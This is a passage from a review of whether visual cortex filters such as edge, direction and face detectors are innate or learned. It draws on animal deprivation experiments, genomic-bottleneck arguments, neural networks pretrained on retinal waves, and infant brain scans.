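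An untrained artificial network usually gives exactly the same response every time it receives the same image, but its filters have no particular preference for edges. A ferret's V1 has this preference before its responses to a repeated image become consistent.

### Opening the eyes too early

To study the effects of earlier visual experience, Griswold and Van Hooser opened one or both eyes of young ferrets 25 days after birth, at least five days early. They kept the animals awake in the laboratory for two hours a day over four days. Control ferrets had the same sessions with their eyes still shut. A month or more later, the researchers recorded from V1 in regions that receive input from only one eye. The table shows averages for cells driven by an eye that opened early, with normal animals for comparison. Temporal frequency is the number of stripes that pass a point each second, and an octave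 is a doubling.

| Measure | Normal opening | One eye early | Both eyes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation index | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Direction index | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Response to the slowest grating, as a share of the best response | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Range of temporal frequencies with a response (octaves) | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Orientation selectivity was slightly higher than normal, and the direction indices did not differ significantly. Tuning for temporal frequency was abnormally broad, and many cells responded strongly to very slow gratings, although the increase for the slowest grating was not statistically significant when both eyes had opened early. Preferences for stripe width hardly changed. Spontaneous firing was much higher in both hemispheres, even in cells driven by an eye that had opened on time.

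Some effects of eight hours of early vision thus persisted after weeks of normal vision. The speed of a grating is its temporal frequency divided by the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, so cells with such broad tuning would give the animal poorer information about speed. Griswold and Van Hooser did not test the ferrets' perception. They point out that people born very prematurely have more trouble detecting motion later in life, even without known damage to the brain or retina, and suggest early vision as one possible cause. They also speculate that closed eyelids protect circuits that are not yet ready for images.

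### Kittens raised among stripes

In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported the best-known attempt to control what an animal sees. They kept kittens in darkness except for some hours each day inside a tall cylinder painted with stripes, vertical for some kittens and horizontal for others. When they later recorded from V1, most cells preferred angles near that of the stripes the kitten had seen, and hardly any preferred angles near the perpendicular.

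Loss alone could produce this result, though many accounts treat it as proof that the cortex learns its filters from images. Suppose a kitten starts with 100 responsive cells, 25 for each of four angles, and sees only vertical stripes. If all 25 vertical cells keep responding but only 15 of the others do, the vertical share rises from 25% to 63% even though no cell has changed its preferred angle. Electrode recordings make loss harder to distinguish from learning because they detect only cells that fire.

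The number of cells that prefer the seen angle is a better test than their share, because the number rises if cells learn that angle but not if cells for other angles are lost. In *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice*, Yoshida, Ozawa and Tanaka (2012) fitted mice with goggles that let them see only vertical patterns. After one week, the density of cells that preferred vertical had gone up and the density for other angles had gone down. They interpret this as cells switching their preference. Loss cannot explain the increase, but the count cannot show whether some of the added cells were previously silent.

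In cats, the result depends on age. Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, fitted kittens with similar goggles. If the kittens started wearing them between 16 and 30 days of age, two weeks were enough to enlarge the part of the map devoted to the angle they saw. If they started after 50 days, that part ended up smaller than normal, which neither simple loss nor simple learning would predict. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need to change their strength, largely prevented the early effect. This suggests that connections actively changed, rather than that unused cells decayed.

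The evidence therefore favours some real learning alongside loss, but the learning is limited. Goggles and cylinders change how many cells prefer each angle, while the cells still detect oriented edges, as they did before the kitten saw anything. Cells exposed to the scrambled gratings come closer to learning something new, since normal development gives no cell a preference for such a sequence.

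### From ferrets and mice to humans

Dark rearing leaves spontaneous activity in place, so researchers have to interfere with that activity directly to test whether a filter depends on it. Finding a tuned cell also does not show that the animal can use the cell's signal. Most of these studies recorded from anaesthetised or passive animals and did not test whether they could tell one angle from another.

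Species differ in ways that affect the conclusions. Mice have no orientation map, and their inhibitory cells become more broadly tuned with experience, while those of ferrets become more sharply tuned. Mouse V1 also has some direction selectivity at eye opening, and this increases only slightly afterwards. Direction-selective cells occur in all layers in cats and ferrets but are largely confined to certain layers in macaques. Gorzek and Trachtenberg defend comparisons across species because all the main tuning properties occur in mice, rats, ferrets, cats and macaques, so a common ancestor probably had them. This supports a shared set of filters, but species may still differ in which filters need visual experience to develop, and they acknowledge that no single study has measured the effect of early experience on all of them.

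Humans resemble macaques more than ferrets. They have orientation maps and are born with open eyes, so the stage of development that a ferret completes behind closed lids happens before birth. Nobody has made comparable single-cell recordings in newborn babies. The closest evidence on direction selectivity that Roy and colleagues cite comes from behaviour. People who had poor vision in both eyes need stronger motion signals to detect movement than people who had at least one good eye. This fits the ferret results, but these people differ from others in more than V1, and a motion test cannot locate the deficit. For orientation, the monkey recordings make it likely that human V1 has edge detectors at birth. Nobody has measured how reliable their first responses are or how many days of vision they need to become stable.

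## How filters can form without sight

A V1 cell prefers a particular angle because of its connections, and in a ferret raised in the dark, images cannot have arranged those connections. A mammal's genome is too small to list them one by one, which would be the simplest alternative.

### The information budget

DNA has four letters, so each letter carries 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold about 6 billion bits, a little under a gigabyte. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with a list of the brain's connections. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or $10^{14}$ synapses. Picking one target neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx 37$ bits, so the whole list takes

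$$10^{14}\times 37=3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter were used to wire the brain. In a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news article, the neuroscientist Alexei Koulakov puts the figure for the cortex alone at 280 terabytes, about 400,000 times the genome's capacity. These numbers are rough, but no plausible correction would make the list fit in the genome. For example, if each neuron could connect only to the nearest 10,000 cells, specifying one target would take 13 bits instead of 37, and the list would still be over 200,000 times too long.

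The genome of a very small animal can have room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would take 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

A mammal cannot inherit a separately chosen strength for every synapse, so its genes must encode rules for wiring, which can be far shorter than the wiring they produce. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, can produce a grid of any size. The genome's limited capacity is therefore no argument against innate edge detectors. A Gabor filter has only a few parameters, and a rule that applied its formula across the cortex while gradually changing the angle would take up very little of the genome.

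Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules selected by evolution. Many animals function too soon after birth to have learned much. A colt walks within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the burrows typical of their biological parents. Zador describes evolution as an outer learning loop that changes the wiring rules across generations, with the number of offspring as feedback, while an inner loop changes synapses in response to experience during a lifetime. An artificial network that starts from random weights has no evolved wiring rules, so its training has to do the work of both loops. On this view, it is unfair to compare the millions of images in a network's training set with what one child sees.

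Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful. A short rule cannot record chance events in particular ancestors' lives, so the rules that get through should be general. Zador points out that genomes can be much larger than ours, with the marbled lungfish's over 40 times the size, which hints that the bottleneck is more than a handicap. The hint is weak, because lungfish genomes consist largely of repeated sequences. Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether a bottleneck favours general rules.

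### A small network that generates a large one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network as the genome of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, in which each digit represents whether the cell carries a particular molecule. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

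To find a good genome, the researchers alternated two steps. They trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network had far fewer parameters, so it could only approximate those weights, and the large network began the next round from the approximation. The table shows how well the large network finally performed on new images with the weights the small network generated, before any further training.

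| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 10% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 10% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 10% | 89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 146-fold | 72% | 10% | 89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 361-fold | 56% | 10% | 89% |

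The digit results look less remarkable next to a simple baseline. *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021) reports that an ordinary trained network with no hidden layer and only 7,840 weights reaches 93% on the same digits. The genome behind the 94% result had about 2,000 parameters, only about four times fewer than this simple network, so much of the 322-fold saving must come from redundancy in the large network. By the estimates above, a human brain would also need roughly 400 to 600 times as much compression as the most compressed network in the table.

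The generated network needs no labelled images, but Shuvaev and colleagues used many to find its genome. Their search is also more efficient than evolution because it copies weights learned in one lifetime into the next generation's genome. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian selection.

The results most relevant to vision come from transferring the weights to a new task. A genome fitted to handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. A genome fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs helped with house numbers as much as directly copying all the trained weights. When only the first layer was transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data with the compressed weights, compared with 4.8 with the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting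 from random weights. The bottleneck therefore favoured general structure in the early filters, where the photographs and house numbers have most in common, but it did not make every layer general. This matches a pattern in animals, whose early visual filters differ less between species than later stages do.

Compression let the CIFAR-10 network start at 76% accuracy but did not make it learn faster. From there, its accuracy rose along the same curve that a randomly initialised network follows after reaching 76%.

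*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2026) describes networks that evolved to learn a task faster without starting out better at it. Midler and Vazquez briefly trained each network in a population and ranked the networks by their performance afterwards. The best became parents, and their offspring inherited the weights the parents had *before* training, with some random noise added. Selection therefore favored networks that learned well, but the offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. One task was to associate items such as "canary" with attributes such as "can fly". After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at this task than those in the first generation, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to learn it, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history.

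With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, the outer loop used about 40 million passes to save about 1,450 per network. That much computation is worthwhile only when it benefits a vast number of descendants, as in evolution. eLife's editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that are trained a little, disturbed with noise and trained again, to show how much selection contributes. Another pointed to earlier algorithms that are nearly the same, and suspected that evolution had merely pushed the representations of all items apart, which would make any later sorting easier. The networks also inherited every weight, so there was no bottleneck limiting what they could inherit. None of the tasks involved images, and the study shows only that an inherited head start can exist without showing in a newborn's performance.

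### Chemical gradients

In the 1940s, Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs, turned their eyes upside down and let the nerves grow back. The animals then lunged downwards at prey above them and never learned to correct the error. The nerve fibres had returned to their old targets in the brain, although different connections would have served the animals better. Sperry proposed that chemical labels guide each fibre to its target.

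Biologists later found molecules that do this. Their amounts change gradually across the tissue, so a few genes can provide thousands of addresses. In mice, fibres from the side of the retina nearest the temple carry many EphA receptors, and fibres from the side nearest the nose carry few. The fibres grow into a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus, which has little of a matching molecule, ephrin-A, at the front and much of it at the back. Ephrin-A repels fibres with EphA receptors, so fibres from the temple side stop near the front, those from the nose side grow on to the back, and the rest settle in order between them. A second pair of gradients orders the other axis of the retina. Together, the gradients produce a map in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain.

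A map of position is not yet an edge detector, but gradients can in principle help to build one. Barabási and Beynon modelled this with a network whose weights are

$$W=X_i\,O\,X_o^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_o$ list how strongly each input and output neuron expresses each gene, and $O$ specifies how strongly the genes in each pair attract each other. In the spatial version of the model, each gene's expression is strongest at one point of the cell sheet and fades with distance, so three numbers describe its pattern. Suppose four genes peak at the corners of a square. A neuron that takes input from cells expressing either of the two left-hand genes receives a signal from the left half of the image. A neuron that takes input from cells expressing either of two diagonally opposite genes has a diagonal filter.

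Barabási and Beynon adjusted the genes by gradient descent until the wiring could recognise digits. A network with a hidden layer of 784 units exceeded 80% accuracy using roughly 150 parameters, about 0.025% of the number of its weights. This is far better compression than Shuvaev and colleagues achieved, probably because neighbouring pixels behave alike and smooth gradients give them similar weights. The model shows that gradients can specify simple filters, but it isn't evidence that gradients in the cortex do so.

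### Orientation from activity that has none

Other models have no built-in instructions about orientation. In 1973, Christoph von der Malsburg simulated a sheet of 338 cortical cells with random connections to a small retina of 19 cells. He showed the retina bars of light at nine angles and let synapses strengthen when the cells at both ends were active together, while keeping each cell's total input strength constant. After twenty rounds, individual cells responded to one angle, and cells with similar preferences lay close together. Because the bars supplied the orientations, the model explained how cells could learn them from sight.

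In 1986, Ralph Linsker simulated a stack of cell layers and fed the first layer pure noise instead of bars, so that no cell's activity was related to its neighbour's. Each cell in the later layers received input from a small patch of the layer below. Neighbouring cells tended to fire together because their patches overlapped, so each new layer received more orderly input than the last. As the synapses adjusted, the model produced cells with a centre and an opposing surround, like those in the retina, and then cells that preferred edges at one angle.

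A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a cell's response is the sum of its inputs $x_j$, each multiplied by a synaptic strength $w_j$. If every synapse changes in proportion to the product of its input and the cell's response, the average change is

$$\Delta w_i\;\propto\;\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between inputs $i$ and $j$. Let four inputs form a square, with a correlation of 0.5 between inputs that share a side and 0.2 between those on a diagonal. There is nothing oriented about this activity, since horizontal and vertical neighbours are equally correlated.

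The synapses compete for a fixed total strength, so only differences between them can grow. A difference between the left and right halves of the square grows at a rate of $1+0.5-0.5-0.2=0.8$, and so does a difference between top and bottom. A checkerboard, in which each input differs from both neighbours, grows at only $1-0.5-0.5+0.2=0.2$. The cell therefore ends up with strong synapses on one side and weak ones on the other, which makes it an edge detector. Tiny random differences at the start determine the edge's angle. The genome needs to specify only the rule and that neighbouring inputs fire together.

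Orientation preferences may even begin without any learning. If a V1 cell happens to get input from a light-preferring retinal cell on the left and a dark-preferring one on the right, it already responds best to a vertical edge. Dario Ringach proposed in 2004 that such haphazard wiring gives V1 its first orientation preferences, which activity could then sharpen. Random weights would produce a rough edge detector when each cell has only a few inputs, all from nearby. The units in an untrained convolutional layer have far more inputs, and their random patterns resemble static.

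### What retinal waves contribute

Real retinas supply better input than Linsker's noise. A retinal wave passes from each cell to its neighbours, so nearby cells fire at nearly the same time. The front of a wave is an edge, with active cells on one side and silent ones on the other. Waves arrive from many directions.

Experiments on animals support a role for this activity, with some limits. Mice that lack one component of a receptor for acetylcholine (the β2 subunit) have abnormal waves and less precise maps of visual space. But they lack the component throughout the brain, not only in the retina, so the abnormal waves may not be the only cause. Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker reported in 1993 that silencing the cortex of young ferrets with a nerve poison kept selectivity for orientation at the weak level of very young animals. In 1997, Michael Weliky and Lawrence Katz artificially made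 the fibres of a ferret's optic nerve fire together. Cells became less selective for orientation, but the overall layout of the orientation map survived.

Orientation selectivity thus needs activity to mature, and activity with the wrong pattern weakens it. But waves do not necessarily determine which angle each cell prefers. The map survived, which suggests that something else, such as haphazard wiring or activity within the cortex itself, had already laid it out or could do so without normal input from the eyes.

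Waves can also carry more specific information. Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that for a few days before a mouse's eyes open, its retinal waves tend to travel in one direction. The waves resemble optic flow, the movement of the scene across the retina as an animal moves forward. Their direction depended on the retinal circuit that later detects motion. When the researchers disrupted this circuit for an extended period, cells in the superior colliculus developed abnormal direction selectivity.

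If this interpretation is right, the mouse has evolved a way to simulate something it will soon see. But this finding is from the mouse midbrain and does not extend to the ferret's cortex, where direction selectivity does not develop in the dark even though the animal has had retinal waves.

### Why edges suit natural images

These mechanisms explain how edge detectors could form but not why they are worth having. Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered a reason in 1996 with sparse coding, which looks for a set of patterns from which any small patch of a photograph can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. Their objective is to minimise

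$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i).$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the patch at each point, $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th pattern, and $a_i$ is the amount of that pattern in the mixture. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second is a penalty for activity, weighted by $\lambda$. One suitable choice for $S$ is $S(a)=|a|$.

Suppose two codes rebuild an image patch equally well, one with activities 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The sum of squares is 1 for both. The sum of absolute values is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so penalising this sum favours the code that concentrates the activity in one unit.

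The algorithm repeats two steps over many patches. It holds the patterns fixed and finds the activities that minimise $E$ for each patch, then holds the activities fixed and adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the error. Olshausen and Field started from random patterns and used patches from photographs of natural scenes. The patterns became small, oriented and striped, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

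Learning a sparse code from photographs produces edge-shaped filters because an outline, such as that of a branch, changes the brightness of a whole row of pixels together. A single unit for that piece of outline can describe it, whereas a code with one unit per pixel needs many active units. Methods that use only the correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture this structure, and on the same photographs they produce patterns that spread across the whole patch. A sparse code also saves an animal energy, since every spike uses some.

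Sparse coding describes what makes a filter good, regardless of how the filter arises. Evolution could have selected wiring rules that produce such filters, or synapses could form them after birth by following a sparse coding rule. The rule doesn't need photographs. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) cites several models in which sparse coding on simulated retinal waves produces receptive fields like those in V1. Waves and photographs both contain edges, so a cortex that applied the same rule before and after eye opening could keep its first filters and refine them.

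The cells in Linsker's model became edge detectors even though its input was noise and nothing in it rewarded sparseness. Finding edge detectors in V1 is therefore weak evidence that the cortex uses sparse coding. Their finer details, such as their range of sizes and shapes, are a better test of whether it does.

### Networks trained on retinal waves

Ligeralde and colleagues tested whether retinal waves could prepare a network for recognising objects. They filmed waves in four retinas from mice 8 to 11 days old, yielding about 60,000 usable frames, and simulated another 237,000. They then used self-supervised learning, which requires no labels, to train a convolutional network to give similar outputs for consecutive frames of the same wave and different outputs for frames from other waves.

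They then froze the network and trained only a final linear layer on photographs. Training on waves helped most when the task was to identify ten particular images after random shifts of up to 16 pixels. On ordinary classification of CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on waves did only slightly better than networks with random weights. Real and simulated waves worked about equally well.

In control experiments, scrambling the pixels within each frame but keeping the frames in order preserved part of the gain on shifted images, while scrambling the order of the frames made the network do worse than one with random weights. Frame order matters because consecutive frames of a wave show roughly the same pattern in a slightly different place, so a network that learns to treat them alike learns to tolerate shifts. A further analysis measured how easily a linear readout could separate groups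 of images at each layer. Separation improved across the layers of the wave-trained network when each group consisted of shifted copies of one image, but it stayed near its theoretical minimum for object categories, which is unsurprising because the waves contain no examples of them.

In *ReWaRD*, Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2023) let the whole network keep learning after its training on waves, as an animal's brain does when the eyes open. They simulated waves with 4,096 combinations of settings for properties such as speed and size, and generated 2,000 images for each. A larger convolutional network learned to identify which combination had produced each image. Many filters in its first layer came to resemble Gabor filters, and most of these persisted after further training on photographs. The table shows accuracy on new photographs after that further training. The learning rate controls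 how much each training step changes the weights.

| Training before the final task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, learning rate 0.01 | ImageNet, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| Simulated retinal waves | 72.3% | 71.0% | 71.8% |

The gain was 12 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million, it was less than 3 points, and at the higher learning rate there was a small loss. A head start in the early filters helps most when images are scarce, because a network with enough photographs learns good filters anyway. Real photographs were still better preparation than waves, since training on ImageNet before CIFAR-100 gave 79.5%. Computer-generated fractals did nearly as well as waves.

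Cappell and colleagues also measured brain predictivity, or how well a linear readout of a network's activity predicts recorded brain responses to new images. Pretraining on waves raised the CIFAR-100 network's V1 score from 0.39 to 0.44. The ImageNet network scored 0.54 for V1 without this pretraining and 0.52 with it.

Neither experiment models development closely. Real retinal waves do not come with one of 4,096 labels, and both experiments trained convolutional networks with backpropagation. These networks had locality and weight sharing built in before training. The cortex is not known to share weights, so waves may have to produce more of the structure there than in these networks.

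### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026) that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. Together they make up over 90% of the human brain by volume. A part of the brain learns from scratch if it "starts out totally useless to the organism", meaning that its signals help the animal survive and reproduce no more often than chance until it has learned something within the animal's lifetime. The brainstem and hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth and account for innate behaviour. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

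Byrnes's theory does not make the cortex a blank slate, because it allows innate learning rules, a complicated innate wiring plan, and learning rates that differ between areas and change with age. A cortex with 50,000 patches, each using a different learning algorithm, would still satisfy the definition. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a related possibility in which evolution built many specific training signals to teach different parts of the cortex what an animal needs. In the terms used earlier, these proposals give the cortex much innate machinery but no innate content.

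One of Byrnes's reasons for the thesis is that the areas of cortex that handle vision, language and movement look alike, which makes sense if they run similar learning algorithms on different inputs. Another is that granule cells, which are small, very numerous neurons found in the cerebellum and in layer 4 of many cortical areas, appear to mix nearby signals at random. If the mixture is random, evolution cannot have prepared the cells that receive it, so they have to learn what the signals mean. Byrnes gives most weight to a less testable reason, which is that years of using the thesis to explain facts about the brain have gone well.

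Ferrets raised in the dark have V1 cells that prefer particular angles. Such recordings from young animals seem to refute the thesis, since edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes, and evolution could have prepared the cortex for them. But these cells may already have learned from retinal waves. That would fit Byrnes's definition, which requires learning within a lifetime but not from the outside world. Byrnes also notes that a baby's brain could have been learning in the womb.

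Much of this disagreement is about words. If waves train an edge detector, it is innate in the sense of being present without visual experience, and it is also learned from scratch in Byrnes's sense. The word "start" is also ambiguous. By eye opening, the cortex has had weeks of spontaneous activity, and because neurons form synapses and fire during the same period, there may be no moment when the wiring is complete and learning has not yet begun. Orientation selectivity alone also does not meet Byrnes's standard for a counterexample, which is usefulness, because a tuned cell does not help the animal until other cells respond appropriately to its signal. Random connections could even produce weakly tuned cells.

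Nativists and Byrnes can describe the same sequence of events differently in a case like the directional waves in mice, so their disagreement is also partly about wording. If evolution shaped the waves to produce a particular kind of filter, a nativist can say that the genome contains the filter indirectly. Byrnes can say that the genome specifies the waves and that the filter is learned from them.

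Other parts of the dispute are factual. One is whether orientation selectivity would appear if the cortex had never been active. The ferret experiments with nerve poison suggest that it would not mature, but weak selectivity was already present when the silencing began, and its origin is unknown. Another is whether connections between the layers of the cortex start out random on a small scale. The mismatch between layer 4 and the layers above it when a ferret's eyes open fits Byrnes's view. However, neighbouring cells in a ferret's layer 4 tend to prefer similar angles, so a cell in the layers above could sample them at random and still receive a fairly consistent signal.

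The most direct test would be whether the visual cortex improves an animal's behaviour before it has had any chance to learn from waves of spontaneous activity or from light. Experimenters would switch off the cortex in newborn animals and check whether they see any worse. They would also need a second group in which they had blocked spontaneous activity from the beginning.

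## What newborns and infants show beyond the early filters

Every scene contains edges, so an edge detector is useful to an animal wherever it grows up. A face detector is useful for only one kind of object, and having one before seeing any faces would require much more specific innate structure. Researchers have looked for such structure mainly in high-level visual cortex, the later areas that respond to objects, faces and scenes (inferior temporal cortex in monkeys, ventrotemporal cortex in humans). In adult monkeys and humans, some patches of this cortex respond far more to faces than to other objects, while others respond most to bodies or scenes. Many researchers came to think of the patches as innate because they lie in much the same places in every individual.

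Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood supply that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one signal for the many thousands of neurons in each. A missing signal in a young animal is hard to interpret. In *Development of visual cortical function in infant macaques*, Van Grootel, Meeson and colleagues (2017) scanned seven young monkeys under anaesthesia. Clear responses to dot patterns appeared well after the ages at which electrodes detect tuned neurons and monkeys can tell such patterns apart.

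### Maps of visual space in newborn monkeys

Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days of age. Film clips evoked almost no signal outside the relay to the cortex and the outer part of V1's map, so they relied instead on the fact that connected areas tend to be active together even without a stimulus. While the monkeys slept or sat quietly with the lights off, they recorded V1's activity in eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees. They then matched every other point in the visual cortex to the band whose activity was most similar.

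More than a year later, when the monkeys could hold their gaze still, the researchers mapped the same brains directly, using rings that swept across a screen. The newborn maps differed from the later ones by 2.2 degrees on average, and by 1.9 degrees in inferior temporal cortex. The newborn correlations also distinguished 16 visual areas and grouped them into the two streams found in adults, which run towards the temporal and parietal lobes.

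The two monkeys had 10 and 18 days of visual experience, but Arcaro and Livingstone argue that vision did not create the maps. Axons grow only about a millimetre a day, so the wiring behind connections this long must have begun before birth. The study cannot show how much newborns vary because it included only two animals, although their results matched closely.

Neither newborn showed any sign of face patches, which appeared at about 200 days. However, activity in the region that would become one of them already followed activity in the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze. A map of visual space also sorts neurons by the shapes they suit. Neurons for central vision have small receptive fields, which suit fine detail and short, curved contours, while those for the periphery suit coarse patterns and long, straight contours. In a monkey scanned at 110 days, before face patches appear,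 regions for central vision already preferred finer stripes than regions for peripheral vision.

Arcaro and Livingstone propose that this map is innate and that experience creates face and scene patches within it. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the central part of the map, which already favours curved shapes. Scenes also activate the peripheral part because they fill more of the visual field. If frequently active connections grow stronger, the patches will form in the same places in every monkey, even without an innate representation of faces.

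### Monkeys raised without faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested whether face patches form without experience of faces by raising three macaques without letting them see any. Their caretakers wore welders' masks and played with them several times a day. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room but let through their sounds and smells. The three monkeys saw faces only in test pictures, and none before they were 90 days old.

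Four normally reared monkeys developed the usual face patches, while the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face responses. To test whether the weak responses were more than noise, the researchers compared scans from different days, leaving out voxels that preferred objects. The pattern of face responses correlated at 0.72 between sessions in normal monkeys and at 0.02 in deprived ones. The deprived monkeys still had a normal map of visual space, and patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the normal places, so the deprivation had not caused general damage.

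Face deprivation also changed what the monkeys looked at. Arcaro and colleagues showed them 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The researchers conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces are important in their lives.

A nativist can reply that the monkeys were born with a face region that deteriorated from disuse, much as orientation selectivity declines when an animal's eyelids are sewn shut. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that an innate region which needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. The limited sensitivity of newborn scans weakens the first point, but films activate much of the visual cortex by about one month, and scans over the following months still showed no patches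 that responded more to faces than to objects. However, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, acknowledge that electrodes have detected individual face-selective neurons in macaques only five and a half weeks old. They suggest that these cells may respond to simple face-like shapes.

The same review reports that the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the animals had lived among faces. It also describes patches that experience created and that could not have evolved. Monkeys that learned to discriminate symbols when young developed symbol patches, again in consistent places, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions selective for its characters.

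Evidence from blind people seems to conflict with the monkey results. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* (2020), N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face region, responded selectively to the faces. Humans therefore don't need to see faces to develop this selectivity. The participants had presumably touched faces all their lives, though, so the result does not show that the selectivity develops without any experience of faces. Competition between inputs could explain the difference from the monkeys. The deprived monkeys constantly saw hands, bodies and toys, and responses to these may have taken over their visual cortex, whereas a blind person's visual cortex receives no images that could crowd out signals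 from touch. No experiment has tested this explanation.

### Scanning awake babies

It is hard to scan infants' brains while they watch pictures because they are seldom both awake and still. Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, scanned 17 infants in a padded coil shaped like a reclined car seat and obtained usable data from nine, aged three to eight months. In eight of these, regions that responded more strongly to faces or scenes were in roughly the same places as in adults.

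Deen and colleagues also compared faces with objects, which is a harder comparison because faces and landscapes differ in many simple ways. They found no region in the infants that responded more to faces than to objects. The reverse comparison revealed clear responses to objects, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. They concluded that the broad layout comes early and that strong selectivity for a single category develops later.

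A larger sample changed the second half of that conclusion. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) pooled two sets of scans, in which 33 infants had enough data for the main test. The study used part of each infant's data to find the voxels that responded most to faces, and the rest to measure how those voxels responded. This prevents a chance fluctuation from both selecting a voxel and making it look selective. Even in the younger half, aged two to five months, a region of the fusiform gyrus responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. So did a region in the superior temporal sulcus, which in adults also processes expressions and voices. A region in the prefrontal cortex showed the same tendency, but in the younger group the difference between faces and objects was not quite significant.

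Recordings from scalp electrodes suggest that responses to faces start later. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) reports reliable ones only after four months of age. Scalp electrodes pick up little activity from the underside of the brain, where the fusiform gyrus lies, and this may explain the difference.

Human infants are ahead of monkeys, which is odd because macaques' vision develops faster. Van Grootel and colleagues found that a macaque's basic visual abilities at 3.3 months match a child's at 13 months. By that ratio, the 200 days a monkey takes to develop face patches correspond to more than two human years. The stimuli may explain some of the gap, since the babies watched films, while researchers used still pictures to define the monkeys' face patches. Arcaro and Livingstone suspect that motion and simple image features explain early preferences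 for films of faces over films of scenes. Their explanation is less convincing for preferences for faces over objects, because Kosakowski and colleagues' control films showed moving toys, hands and feet.

Infants are carried and pushed around for months before they can crawl, so researchers can test whether the brain's response to scenes depends on moving around independently. Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, scanned 32 infants aged two to nine months and found that all three regions that process scenes in adults already responded preferentially to scenes. This was true even in infants who had never moved around by themselves, so the preference does not depend on practice at navigating.

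Kamps and colleagues also estimated how much the infants had seen. They texted 222 parents at random times over five days to ask whether their baby was moving and which way it was facing. From the replies, they calculated that infants in the younger half of the sample, with an average age of 3.7 months, had spent about 286 waking hours in motion, 147 of them facing forwards. If passive viewing produces scene regions, it must do so within that time. If the learning were slow, selectivity should increase with age. It did not clearly do so, but measurements from single infants are noisy enough to hide a gradual rise.

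### Twelve kinds of object at two months

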